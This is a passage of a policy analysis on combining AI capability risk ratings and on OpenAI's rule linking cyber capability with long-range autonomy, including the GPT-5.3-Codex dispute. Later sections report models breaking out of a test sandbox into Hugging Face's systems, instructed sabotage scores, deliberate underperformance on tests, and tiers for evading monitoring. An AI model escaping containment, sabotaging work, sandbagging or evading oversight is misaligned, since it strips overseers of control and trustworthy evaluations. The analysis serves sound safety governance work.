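An ordinary weighted average gives each category one weight, so it can't make hacking ability count for more in a model that can work by itself. Marichal notes that analysts often get around this by defining criteria that are independent, or that they assume are independent, and that this biases the evaluation.

The Choquet integral and the Sugeno integral are more flexible averages that give a weight to every group of categories. The group of all four has a weight of 1, the empty group has a weight of 0, and adding a category to a group can't lower its weight. A pair can weigh more than its two members put together if the capabilities reinforce each other, or less if they overlap. Here is one invented set of weights:

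| Group of categories | Weight |
|---|---|
| Any single category | 0.4 |
| Cybersecurity and autonomy | 0.9 |
| Any other pair | 0.6 |
| Cybersecurity, autonomy and one more | 0.95 |
| Any other three | 0.7 |
| All four | 1 |

To calculate the Choquet integral, put the model's four levels in order from lowest to highest and call them x₍₁₎ to x₍₄₎. Then

result = x₍₁₎ × (weight of all four) + (x₍₂₎ − x₍₁₎) × (weight of the top three) + (x₍₃₎ − x₍₂₎) × (weight of the top two) + (x₍₄₎ − x₍₃₎) × (weight of the top one)

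Each term covers one rise in level and multiplies it by the weight of the categories that reach the higher level. With the codes 0, 1, 2 and 3 for Low to Critical, Model R's levels in order are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The only rise is from the second to the third, and the two categories above it are cybersecurity and autonomy:

R = 0 × 1 + 0 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.9

By the same method, S scores 0.6, P scores 0.8 and Q scores 1. The integral gives R and S different scores, which an equally weighted average can't do. But R is still below 1, the code for Medium. Raising the pair's weight to its limit of 1 would bring R up to Medium, the highest level any choice of weights can give it.

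P also comes out below Medium, even though its cybersecurity level is High. To rate P as High, the developer would have to give cybersecurity a weight of 1 by itself. If it did this for every category, all larger groups would also have a weight of 1, since adding a category can't lower the weight. The integral would then always equal the highest category level, so the rule would no longer take combinations into account.

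The developer can avoid the limit by giving the overall scale its own cut-offs. If an overall High starts at 0.8, then P, Q and R are High and S isn't. A single Medium scores 0.4, and three Mediums that don't include both cybersecurity and autonomy score 0.7, so those models also stay below High. The integral then only ranks the models, and the developer decides where High begins. A score of 0.8 means something different on the overall scale than on the category scale.

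The Choquet integral also depends on the distances between the codes, and Marichal recommends it only for scales where those distances are meaningful. For ordinal scales, Marichal recommends the Sugeno integral, and *A new characterization of the discrete Sugeno integral* (2018) also stresses its importance for such scales. The Sugeno integral's weights can be levels instead of numbers. Each group of categories gets a value, which is the lower of the group's weight and the lowest level in the group. The result is the highest of these values.

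In Model R, every group that includes CBRN or persuasion produces Low, because its lowest level is Low. The three remaining groups are cybersecurity, autonomy, and the two together, and the lowest level in each is Medium. Even if the developer gives the pair a weight of Critical, the pair still produces Medium, the lower of its weight and its lowest level. Model Q also gets Medium, for the same reason.

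A more general result in Marichal's survey explains why this keeps happening. Suppose a rule never lowers the rating when a category's level rises, and renumbering the scale without changing its order never changes which level the rule picks. The rule must then consist entirely of minimums and maximums, such as "the higher of CBRN and the lower of cybersecurity and autonomy", so its result is always the level of one of the categories.

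A rule that uses only the order of the levels can't raise the overall rating above the highest category's level in response to a dangerous combination. To do that, the developer has to refer to particular levels, such as Medium and High, and rely on their written definitions. The table shows six ways of raising the rating.

| Rule | P | Q | R | S | What the developer must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
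| Conjunction clause for cybersecurity and autonomy | High | High | High | Medium | The capabilities and their levels |
| Two Mediums count as High | High | High | High | High | The number of Mediums |
| Sum with extra points for cybersecurity and autonomy | High | High | High | Medium | Codes, cut-offs and the points for each pair |
| Highest-rated threat scenario | High | High | Medium | High | The scenarios and what each requires |
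| Full lookup table | As written | As written | As written | As written | Up to 256 ratings |
| Combined category for autonomous hacking | High | Depends on tests | Depends on tests | Probably Medium | New thresholds and tests |

### Adding a conjunction clause

The simplest change is to keep the highest-category rule and add one sentence, such as "If cybersecurity and model autonomy are both at least Medium, the overall rating is at least High." This raises Q and R to High and leaves P and S unchanged. Of the 16 profiles with no category above Medium, four get a different rating, because CBRN and persuasion can each be Low or Medium. Among the five models OpenAI rated, only deep research's rating would change.

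A developer that has drawn a fault tree can turn each minimal cut set into a clause. The intrusion example had two. One was Medium in persuasion, cybersecurity and autonomy, which gives a clause with three conditions. Q meets all three and R doesn't, so R would stay at Medium. The other included High in cybersecurity, so the highest-category rule already covers it. The shorter clause, which covers only cybersecurity and autonomy, is appropriate if attackers can easily get convincing messages elsewhere.

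The clause also needs to work at higher levels. As written above, it doesn't change the rating of a model that is High in both cybersecurity and autonomy, because that model is already High overall. If the developer thinks the two capabilities reinforce each other at every level, it could set the overall rating one level above the lower of the two capability ratings. R would then be High, and a model with two Highs would be Critical. This version needs an exception for Low, or a model that is Low in everything would become Medium.

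A developer can write one clause for each dangerous combination. Two clauses are enough for the two dangerous pairs that no plain sum can express, because each clause names its own pair and doesn't affect the others.

Clauses suit a developer that can name a few combinations and explain why each is a concern. Anyone can check whether a profile meets the conditions, and reviewers can challenge the reasoning behind a particular clause. However, a combination nobody has listed gets no extra attention.

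### Counting moderate levels

A counting rule doesn't require a list of dangerous combinations. If the rule gives an overall rating of High to any profile with at least two Mediums, then Q, R and S are all High. This rule raises 11 of the 16 profiles that have no category above Medium.

Marichal calls a rule "symmetric" if swapping scores between categories doesn't change the result, and considers such a rule appropriate when the criteria are equally important. A symmetric rule for combining risk levels also assumes that every pair of categories is equally dangerous. A developer that has studied the threat scenarios will probably know that this is false, and would be better off with clauses for specific combinations.

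Counting is more useful as a temporary rule for a developer that hasn't done that work. The developer could also use it to decide which models to review more closely, rather than which to stop. A count of two would have selected four of the five models OpenAI rated under its 2023 framework, all except GPT-4o. That is a lot of releases to delay, but a reasonable number to review.

### Adding points for a pair

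A developer that already uses a sum can add points when two named categories are both at least Medium. With the codes 0, 1, 5 and 25 and a cut-off of 5 for High, the sum by itself gives the same ratings as the highest-category rule. Suppose the developer adds 3 points for cybersecurity with autonomy:

| | Sum of the four codes | Points for the pair | Total | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
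| Model P | 5 | 0 | 5 | High |
| Model Q | 4 | 3 | 7 | High |
| Model R | 2 | 3 | 5 | High |
| Model S | 2 | 0 | 2 | Medium |

If 25 is the cut-off for Critical, this produces the same ratings as the conjunction clause for all 256 profiles. A model that has neither the pair nor a High can have at most three Mediums, for a total of 3. A model with four Highs reaches 23 with the extra points, which is below the cut-off for Critical.

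The sum is more useful when the pair is worrying but does not justify a High by itself. With 2 extra points instead of 3, R scores 4 and stays at Medium, but a model with one more Medium scores 5 and is rated High. With 1 extra point, only Q reaches High. The number of extra points determines how much other capability a model needs, besides the pair, to be rated High.

Extra points for pairs can also account for a combination of three capabilities. If each pair among persuasion, cybersecurity and autonomy earns 1 extra point, a model with Medium in all three scores 6, with 3 points for the individual ratings and 3 for the pairs. A model with Medium in only two of them scores 3, or 4 if it is also Medium in CBRN.

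Four categories have six pairs, so the developer has to set six bonuses as well as the codes and cut-offs. The Choquet integral also needs many numbers. It gives a weight to each of the 16 groups that four categories can form, and only the weights of the empty group and the full group are fixed, which leaves 14 to choose. If only pairs interact, there are four values for the categories and six for the pairs, but they have to add up to 1, so the developer chooses nine. Setting nine numbers well would take a lot of evidence, and developers have very little for AI.

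### How the EPA allows for weak evidence

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses chemical mixtures using a correction for pairs of chemicals that depends on how good the evidence is. The EPA's *Supplementary Guidance for Conducting Health Risk Assessment of Chemical Mixtures* (Choudhury, Cogliano and colleagues, 2000) sets out the method. *Evaluation of the Interaction-Based Hazard Index Formula Using Data on Four Trihalomethanes* (Hertzberg, Teuschler and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it on mice.

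The starting point is the ordinary hazard index (HI). An assessor divides the exposure to each chemical by its reference dose to get a hazard quotient (HQ), then adds up the quotients. A total of 1 or less means no significant health concern. A higher total may lead to further investigation or to controls on exposure.

The interaction-based version multiplies each quotient by a correction for every other chemical in the mixture:

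HI with interactions = Σⱼ HQⱼ × Σₖ (fⱼₖ × M^(B × g)), where k runs over the chemicals other than j

M is the largest factor by which the pair's interaction could change the toxicity, and the EPA's default is 5. B is a weight for the evidence that chemical k affects the toxicity of chemical j. It is positive if the pair is more toxic than addition predicts, and negative if it is less toxic. The terms f and g adjust for the proportions of the mixture. f is chemical k's share of the hazard from all the chemicals other than j, and g is 1 when the pair's two quotients are equal and smaller when they aren't. M, B and g can differ from pair to pair.

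For two chemicals with equal quotients, f and g are both 1, so the formula is simply HI × M^B. Suppose each quotient is 0.4, which gives an ordinary index of 0.8. With the default M of 5, the EPA's evidence weights have the following effect:

| Evidence for the interaction | Weight if more toxic together | Resulting index | Weight if less toxic together | Resulting index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly relevant to humans | 1 | 4.0 | −1 | 0.16 |
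| Relevant animal studies | 0.75 | 2.7 | −0.5 | 0.36 |
| Plausible, but possibly not relevant | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Addition demonstrated, or assumed because of poor data | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The weights are designed so that plausible evidence is enough to raise the index above 1, but lowering it requires at least a relevant animal study. A model developer could likewise accept a weak argument for raising a rating but require good evidence before letting one capability offset another.

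The EPA's numbers don't transfer to AI, because risk levels aren't doses. The idea of scaling the correction by the evidence does. Suppose the developer multiplies the 3 extra points for cybersecurity and autonomy by an evidence weight:

| Evidence weight | Extra points | Which models without a High become High |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Any with the pair at Medium |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | Those with the pair and at least one more Medium |
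| 0.5 | 1.5 | Only Q |
| 0 | 0 | None |

The correction covers only pairs. *Chemical Mixtures*, a review of how toxicologists assess them, gives the example of a chemical that makes a second one more toxic by damaging the liver, which normally breaks the second one down. This is similar to an AI capability that weakens the safeguard against another. With three chemicals, the assessor considers each pair and assumes that any three-way interaction matters less. That assumption would be wrong for the invented intrusion, which requires all three Medium capabilities.

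### Rating each threat scenario

The developer can also rate threat scenarios instead of combinations of categories. It gives each scenario a risk level based on whether the model can supply what the scenario requires, and the highest level becomes the overall rating.

The example below uses the intrusion from the previous section and a second scenario, in which a model writes a dangerous research proposal and persuades a biology laboratory to approve it. We assume that Medium in both CBRN and persuasion is enough for the second scenario, and that either scenario is rated High if the model can supply everything it requires and Low otherwise. The first row keeps the ordinary category levels to cover attacks that need only one capability.

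| Scenario | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that need one capability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Network intrusion | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Dangerous research proposal | Low | High | Low | High |
| Highest | High | High | Medium | High |

A scenario can be rated higher than any of the capabilities it uses, so taking the highest scenario rating doesn't bring back the earlier limit.

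So far this is equivalent to writing a set of conjunction clauses. But a scenario rating can also use evidence that the category levels leave out. Reviewers can test a difficult step directly, or give a lower rating to a scenario that would cause less damage. They can also revise one scenario without changing any category's definition when another company releases a model that makes a step easier.

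OpenAI already does some of the work that such a rule requires. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, it develops risk scenarios and threat models, and tests for the threats it has identified. But it then sorts the results into tiers for each category, so a scenario that crosses two categories has no tier of its own.

This approach is probably the best of the six for a developer with a team that can maintain the scenarios, because the rating stays close to the harm the developer is trying to prevent. But it is harder for outsiders to check than a published clause, which anyone can apply to a published profile. Publishing every step of a realistic attack could help attackers, so an auditor would need confidential access.

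### Writing out the whole table

Any rule based on the category levels can be written as a table with one row for each combination of levels. The developer could ask experts to fill in this table instead of looking for a formula.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard for rating the severity of software flaws, has moved toward a rule that takes combinations into account. Version 3 calculated its main score with an equation. According to NIST (2022), people had questioned the equation because some of its features were unintuitive and the specification didn't justify them. NIST therefore tested how well the equation captured the expert opinion of the people who maintain CVSS.

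For version 4, the developers started from the experts' opinions. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes about 15 million possible combinations of answers about a flaw, which the developers sorted into 270 groups. They asked experts to compare combinations that represented the groups, then used the comparisons to order the groups from least to most severe. Users look up a group's score in a table. *CVSS v4*, an implementation by the cybersecurity coordination centre CERT/CC, leaves out the numerical scores and uses the table to assign a rating directly, such as Medium, High or Critical.

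The AI scheme has 256 profiles, slightly fewer than the 270 groups in CVSS, so a full table is feasible. Comparing every pair of profiles would be impractical, because in 22,896 of the 32,640 pairs each profile is higher than the other in at least one category, and someone would have to judge which is riskier overall.

The developer can avoid most of this work by keeping the highest-category rule wherever a category is High or Critical. That leaves 16 profiles. The one with four Lows is Low, and the four with a single Medium are Medium. Experts then have to decide only the remaining 11:

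- six profiles with two Mediums
- four profiles with three Mediums
- one profile with four Mediums, which is Model Q

Rating each of these Medium or High gives 2,048 possible tables. Only 114 are consistent, meaning that an extra Medium never lowers the rating. For example, if the experts rate R High, they must also give a High rating to Q and to the two profiles that add one Medium to R.

The experts still need a standard for deciding what counts as High. They could compare each of the 11 profiles with the least dangerous profile that has a single High, and give a combination of Mediums the same rating if they think it is at least as dangerous. This lets people who know the subject judge the argument about P and Q directly, without having to agree on how many Mediums equal a High.

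A table suits cases where many combinations matter and the judgements don't follow a simple pattern. The developer should publish a reason for each row, because outsiders would find an unexplained table harder to challenge than a clause. The developer also has to redo the table when the meaning of a level changes. For example, if OpenAI redefined Medium in autonomy, the 11 rows would need new answers even if the experts' views about attacks stayed the same.

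The CVSS experts were comparing kinds of flaws that attackers have exploited for decades, an advantage that AI experts lack. The *User Guide* also warns that the base score measures severity, not risk. An AI table based on capability levels would have the same limitation because it wouldn't account for who can use the model.

### Making the combination a category of its own

The last option is to test the combination directly and score it as a new category. The developer might define a category for autonomous hacking, write the four levels for it, and measure how far a model can get through a realistic operation without help. The overall rating would still be the highest level reached in any category. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers are similar in that they combine autonomy, deception and unauthorised action.

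For Models Q and R, the existing levels don't determine the result. Two models with R's profile could get different ratings if one is good at using its hacking skills over a long operation and the other keeps losing track of the task. A clause would give both the same rating. The main reason to prefer a combined category, when the combination is important enough, is that the developer measures the interaction instead of guessing it from the separate levels.

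The new category doesn't need special mathematics, and it can have its own safeguards. It may overlap with cybersecurity, but the rule takes the maximum, and counting the same ability twice doesn't raise a maximum as it would a sum.

Testing a combination takes the most work, because someone has to define what Medium and High mean for it and build exercises that need both capabilities at once. Doing this for all 11 combinations would be far too much work, but it makes sense for one or two that appear in many threat scenarios, with clauses for the rest.

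### Whether these rules only encode guesses

A sceptic could object that such rules make guesses look methodical. Nobody has measured whether the combination of cybersecurity and autonomy should add 3 points or none. A clause based on an imagined attack might stop a harmless model, and a rule with many adjustable numbers gives the developer more opportunities to get the answer it wants than the highest-category rule, which has nothing to adjust.

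The usual answer is that leaving out the interaction is also a guess. A sum without extra points for a pair treats the interaction as zero, and so does the highest-category rule when it gives Q the same rating as a model with one Medium. The EPA's evidence table makes this assumption explicit by giving a weight of 0 both to chemicals that assessors know to be additive and to chemicals with poor data.

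In toxicology, it is often reasonable to assume zero interaction. *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk* states that relevant interactions between chemicals are uncommon at low levels of exposure, which gives an assessor a reason to start from simple addition. AI developers don't have comparable evidence about moderate capabilities, so they can't justify assuming zero interaction in the same way.

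Still, showing that zero is a guess doesn't show that another number is better. The EPA formula's test results show that improving on simple addition can be hard. Hertzberg and colleagues gave mice four by-products of water disinfection, singly, in pairs and all together. In one of the four-chemical mixtures, a dose of 0.355 millimoles per kilogram a day raised relative liver weight by 10%. Simple addition predicted 0.455. The formula, using interactions measured in equal mixtures of two chemicals, predicted 0.396, cutting the error by more than half.

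It did worse on a liver enzyme for the same mixture. Hertzberg and colleagues calculated these indices for a dose of 1 millimole per kilogram a day, using an effect of 10% as the reference:

| How the interactions were set | Index |
|---|---|
| No interactions | 6.0 |
| Sizes measured in pairs of chemicals | 4.4 |
| The EPA's default size of 5 | 12.1 |

The mixture produced the effect at a dose of 0.110, for an index of about 9. The default was too high by about as much as simple addition was too low. Correcting for the measured interactions moved the index in the wrong direction, so even good data on pairs didn't predict the effect of all four chemicals together. The results for the enzyme were better in most of the other comparisons, but this one is a good reason not to treat a pair correction as a measurement.

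The choice between two guesses should therefore depend partly on the consequences of getting each wrong. A developer that wrongly assumes no interaction may release a model that can carry out a serious attack, while one that wrongly assumes a strong interaction delays a harmless model or restricts who can use it. The second mistake can be expensive, and a developer that makes it often will be tempted to drop the rule. But the first is harder to reverse, because the developer can't recall a model that has been available for anyone to download.

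A developer can also match the response to the strength of the evidence, as the EPA does with its weights. If the developer has only a plausible scenario, a clause could require a direct test of the combination before release without changing the rating. If the test shows that the model can carry out the steps together, the clause could raise the rating to High. Q and R would then both have to pass a test that the highest-category rule doesn't require, and the developer wouldn't first have to invent a number for the interaction.

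## OpenAI's two-condition rule for cyber capability and autonomy

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework contains something close to a two-condition rule for models that are good at hacking and can also work for a long time without human direction. In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether the rule applies only to models with both abilities or to any model that is good at hacking.

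### The wording in the framework

The framework's main table lists two risks from a model that is High in cybersecurity. The first is that attackers could use it to automate and scale up their operations. The second is that a model able to get past sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate every other risk.

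The next column lists what OpenAI has to do about these risks. One item requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" (heavy use of the model inside the company) but doesn't mention autonomy.

Long-range autonomy appears again in a second table, which covers research categories. OpenAI studies these areas but tracks them less closely, either because it can't yet measure them rigorously or because they matter mainly by weakening safeguards against other risks. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, including deceiving people when the attack requires it.

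If a model has this ability and is also High or Critical in any tracked category, the table calls for a misalignment safeguards report. The report sets out how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Similarly, if a model can undermine its own safeguards, for example by deceiving its overseers, and is High in any tracked category, OpenAI's case for its safeguards has to hold up despite that ability. The column containing these rules is headed "Potential response", so they are weaker commitments than the ones in the main table.

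When OpenAI split up its old autonomy category, it moved long-range autonomy to the research list because it considered the threat models too immature. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz strongly disliked the change, arguing that autonomy was emerging quickly and that OpenAI should track it at the top level.

### Two ways to read the duty

On the single-condition reading, any model that is High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and the remark about autonomy only explains why. On the two-condition reading, such a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy.

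The wording favours the single-condition reading. The other duties in the same cell, such as tighter security, apply to every model that is High in cybersecurity, and nothing marks this duty as different. OpenAI also used an explicit "if" in the research table and could have done so here. When the framework came out, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards.

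The purpose of the duty best supports the two-condition reading. OpenAI calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row from a misaligned model is the one involving autonomy. A model that can find software flaws but loses track of its task after an hour probably can't run a long campaign against its developer.

But the framework's appendix already allows for such a model. It lists five claims a developer can make to show that a misaligned model wouldn't cause severe harm: the model can't act autonomously, it has good values, it follows instructions reliably, overseers would catch it, or it lacks the access it would need. The appendix suggests a test of long-range autonomy as evidence for the first claim. That claim would have little use if the duty applied only to models that already had long-range autonomy.

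The two readings therefore differ most when nobody can measure autonomy well:

| What the developer knows about long-range autonomy | If High cybersecurity is enough | If both conditions are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The model has it | The duty applies | The duty applies |
| The model lacks it | The duty applies, but the test results can help satisfy it | No duty |
| No reliable test exists | The duty applies, and the developer needs another argument | The framework doesn't settle it |

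### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, fell into the last row. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch OpenAI treated, as a precaution, as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have evidence that the model had long-range autonomy or was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control. It also acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes command-line tasks.

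OpenAI had one relevant safeguard, which was monitoring its staff's use of Codex models. It had done this for five months and believed the results suggested a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring didn't happen in real time, so it couldn't stop harm as it occurred. OpenAI conceded that the monitoring wasn't adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, so it couldn't rely on the monitoring alone to satisfy the single-condition reading.

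In a note in the system card, OpenAI said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant that the safeguards are necessary when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own commitments and therefore California law. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and it prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Penalties could run into millions of dollars.

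The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

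Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents weren't ambiguous. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The public record contains an allegation and a denial, but no legal finding.

In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz also found the original wording unambiguous. He argued that OpenAI would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading, because a company that can't rule out High autonomy should treat the model as High. OpenAI had applied this reasoning to the model's cyber capability but not to its autonomy. This inconsistency is a more serious problem for OpenAI than the wording, because rewriting the sentence to require both conditions wouldn't resolve it.

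Mowshowitz also noted that enforcing such commitments by law may punish a company for writing good commitments and admitting that it hasn't met them. Another company could avoid the problem by promising less. Still, if a developer can interpret an unclear commitment in its own favour after testing a model, outsiders can't rely on that commitment when they judge the release.

### Evidence about the model's autonomy

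The system card contains evidence on both sides. In OpenAI's simulated networks, the model had to plan and carry out a multi-step attack without being shown the route. It completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one, it kept control of a remote machine over unreliable connections, which OpenAI called an indicator of "stronger long-horizon control and recovery behaviors". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.

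OpenAI's test networks had no active defenders and fewer distractions than a real network. The model still failed two scenarios that involved evading defences or hijacking network infrastructure. The security company Irregular tested the model on another set of multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of them. During these tests, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, and the testers had to restart it.

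These results make it hard to treat autonomy as a separate condition that GPT-5.3-Codex clearly failed to meet, though they don't prove that the model had long-range autonomy. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, which is close to OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. That definition uses a cyberattack as its example. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had this ability. A model could also reach High by finding and exploiting important flaws, without being able to run a long campaign, but OpenAI couldn't say that only this route applied.

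Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex short machine-learning tasks and told it to sabotage another model. It scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human experts. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. The experiment didn't test whether the model would attempt sabotage without instructions, or whether it could hide its work under realistic monitoring. The results suggest that if the autonomy tests are wrong, the main protection would be the model's low inclination to misbehave.

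### After the Hugging Face incident

The dispute reopened in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and a more capable unreleased model. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026), the models reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "so where are the safeguards now".

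The incident closely matches the risk in OpenAI's table, because the models hacked their way out of a sandbox and then kept going without direction. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same five months earlier, since the models involved were newer. The framework also requires the safeguards only for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could argue that an evaluation isn't a deployment, and the framework doesn't define "large-scale".

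A smaller incident shows why scale of use may be the wrong threshold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a few staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. Because this was limited internal use, a duty that starts at large-scale deployment might not have applied.

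OpenAI's later safeguards depend less on estimates of autonomy. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses that involved tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that used tools.

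Tool access is much easier to establish than long-range autonomy. The new trigger also covers models that are only moderately good at hacking, if someone deploys them internally with tools. But monitoring is only one of the safeguards that a misalignment report would cover, so it doesn't replace a judgement on whether the model is safe to use.

### Models that the clause misses

The invented profiles show how narrow the clause is, although the comparison is approximate because they use the 2023 levels. The last row gives the conjunction clause from the previous section.

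| Rule | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards if cybersecurity is High | Applies | No | No | No |
| Safeguards if cybersecurity is High and the model has long-range autonomy | No | No | No | No |
| Higher rating if cybersecurity and autonomy are both at least Medium | No | Applies | Applies | No |

Neither reading of OpenAI's duty covers Model R, which combines moderate hacking ability with moderate autonomy. On the single-condition reading, the duty applies to any model rated High in cybersecurity. Adding autonomy as a second condition narrows the duty, because some of those models no longer trigger it. To cover combinations of moderate capabilities, a clause has to include some models rated below High.

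The rule in the research table extends the misalignment report to autonomous models that are High in biology or self-improvement, although the main table doesn't require safeguards against misalignment for either. This could matter for a model like GPT-5.2-Codex, which fell short of High in cybersecurity because its attacks weren't consistent enough. OpenAI had treated its other GPT-5 models as High in biology, so if it had found that GPT-5.2-Codex had long-range autonomy, the model's biology rating could still have triggered the report. Model R isn't High in any category, so this rule doesn't cover it either.

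### Putting autonomy and deception on one scale

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes a different approach to the same danger. Its loss-of-control category covers models that humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers according to their autonomy, their ability to deceive and their potential to take unauthorised action:

| Tier | Ability to do long tasks | Ability to deceive or avoid control |
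|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but not at the level of an expert | Deceives in narrow situations when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for extended periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

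This scale rates autonomy separately, even if the model isn't High in cybersecurity. Like the combined category for autonomous hacking, it also covers combinations of abilities. For example, a Tier 2 model might hide flaws in software well enough to pass expert review, or exploit gaps in the systems that monitor it.

However, each tier describes several abilities, and OpenAI doesn't say whether a model needs all of them to qualify or just one. Suppose a model matches an expert on long tasks but deceives only when heavily prompted. If Tier 2 requires both abilities, the model stays in Tier 1 despite its autonomy. If either ability is enough, it is in Tier 2 even though it is fairly easy to monitor.

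GPT-5.3-Codex falls between the descriptions of Tier 1 and Tier 2. Apollo found that it sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests even without a goal that called for this, which goes beyond Tier 1. But this doesn't show that it could reliably evade detection, as Tier 2 requires.

The tiers are also less definite about what OpenAI must do. In its section on safety mitigations, OpenAI says that measures will suit the model's capability and deployment, but it doesn't attach particular safeguards to each tier. It calls the tiers outside self-improvement exploratory and says they may change substantially. OpenAI names this document as its framework under the California law, so the lack of specific duties leaves a regulator with less to check than the disputed sentence did.

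### How to write a clearer clause

A developer could avoid most of this dispute by putting every condition into the duty itself. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, it might write:

> Before employees use the model with tools, we will put the listed safeguards against misalignment in place. We may omit them only if the named autonomy test shows that the model cannot complete attacks that take a skilled person more than eight hours. If we have no valid test, we will treat the model as autonomous.

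The eight-hour figure is invented, and the right number would depend on the threat scenario. The developer would also have to name the test, set a passing score, and say how much human help counts as direction. A score on general computer tasks may not show how long a model can keep an attack going. The explanation of the risk can stay in a separate column, but a reader should be able to tell when the duty applies without it.

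The last sentence of the clause resolves the problem that arose with GPT-5.3-Codex by counting an unmeasured ability as present. This also gives the developer a reason to build a test, since a result showing that the ability is absent would remove the duty to apply safeguards. If an unmeasured ability counted as absent, a developer could avoid that duty by not having a test.

This default could be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, and a developer might pay this for a model that can't do much by itself. If that is too expensive, the developer could limit the model to a small group of users and keep it away from sensitive systems while testing its autonomy. That would be safer than taking the lack of proof that the model is autonomous as a reason to give the whole company access.

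The clause still wouldn't apply to Model R. The developer would have to add a case for Medium cybersecurity with Medium autonomy, and define both levels. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no Medium level, so OpenAI would first have to decide how much hacking ability below High is enough to matter.

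## Rating when scores are uncertain or safeguards are shared

The worked examples so far have treated a model's levels as known, but testers can rate a category too high or too low, and safeguards can fail. A rule for combinations depends on several levels at once, so it matters whether these mistakes and failures happen separately or together.

### How errors pass through each rule

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 5% chance of rating any category one level too high, and that mistakes in different categories are independent. Model Q is Medium in all four categories, so a single mistake makes it High under the highest-category rule. The chance of at least one is

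1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

With ten categories at Medium, the chance would be 40%, even if each test is as good as before.

Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of rating each category one level too low. The highest-category rule misses Model P 10% of the time, because P has only one High rating. A clause for cybersecurity and autonomy needs both ratings to be right, so it misses Model R 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²).

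The table shows the two kinds of mistake separately. A false alarm is an overall rating of High for a model that the rule would rate Medium if the category levels were correct.

| Rule for an overall High | Model it should rate High | Chance of a miss | Model it should rate Medium | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any High | P | 10% | Q | 18.5% |
| Any High, or Medium in cybersecurity and autonomy | R | 19% | Medium in cybersecurity only | 9.8% |
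| Any High, or Medium in cybersecurity, autonomy and persuasion | Q | 27.1% | R | 14.3% |
| Any High, or at least two Mediums | R | 19% | Medium in cybersecurity only | 18.5% |
| Any High, or four Mediums | Q | 34.4% | Medium in three categories | 18.5% |

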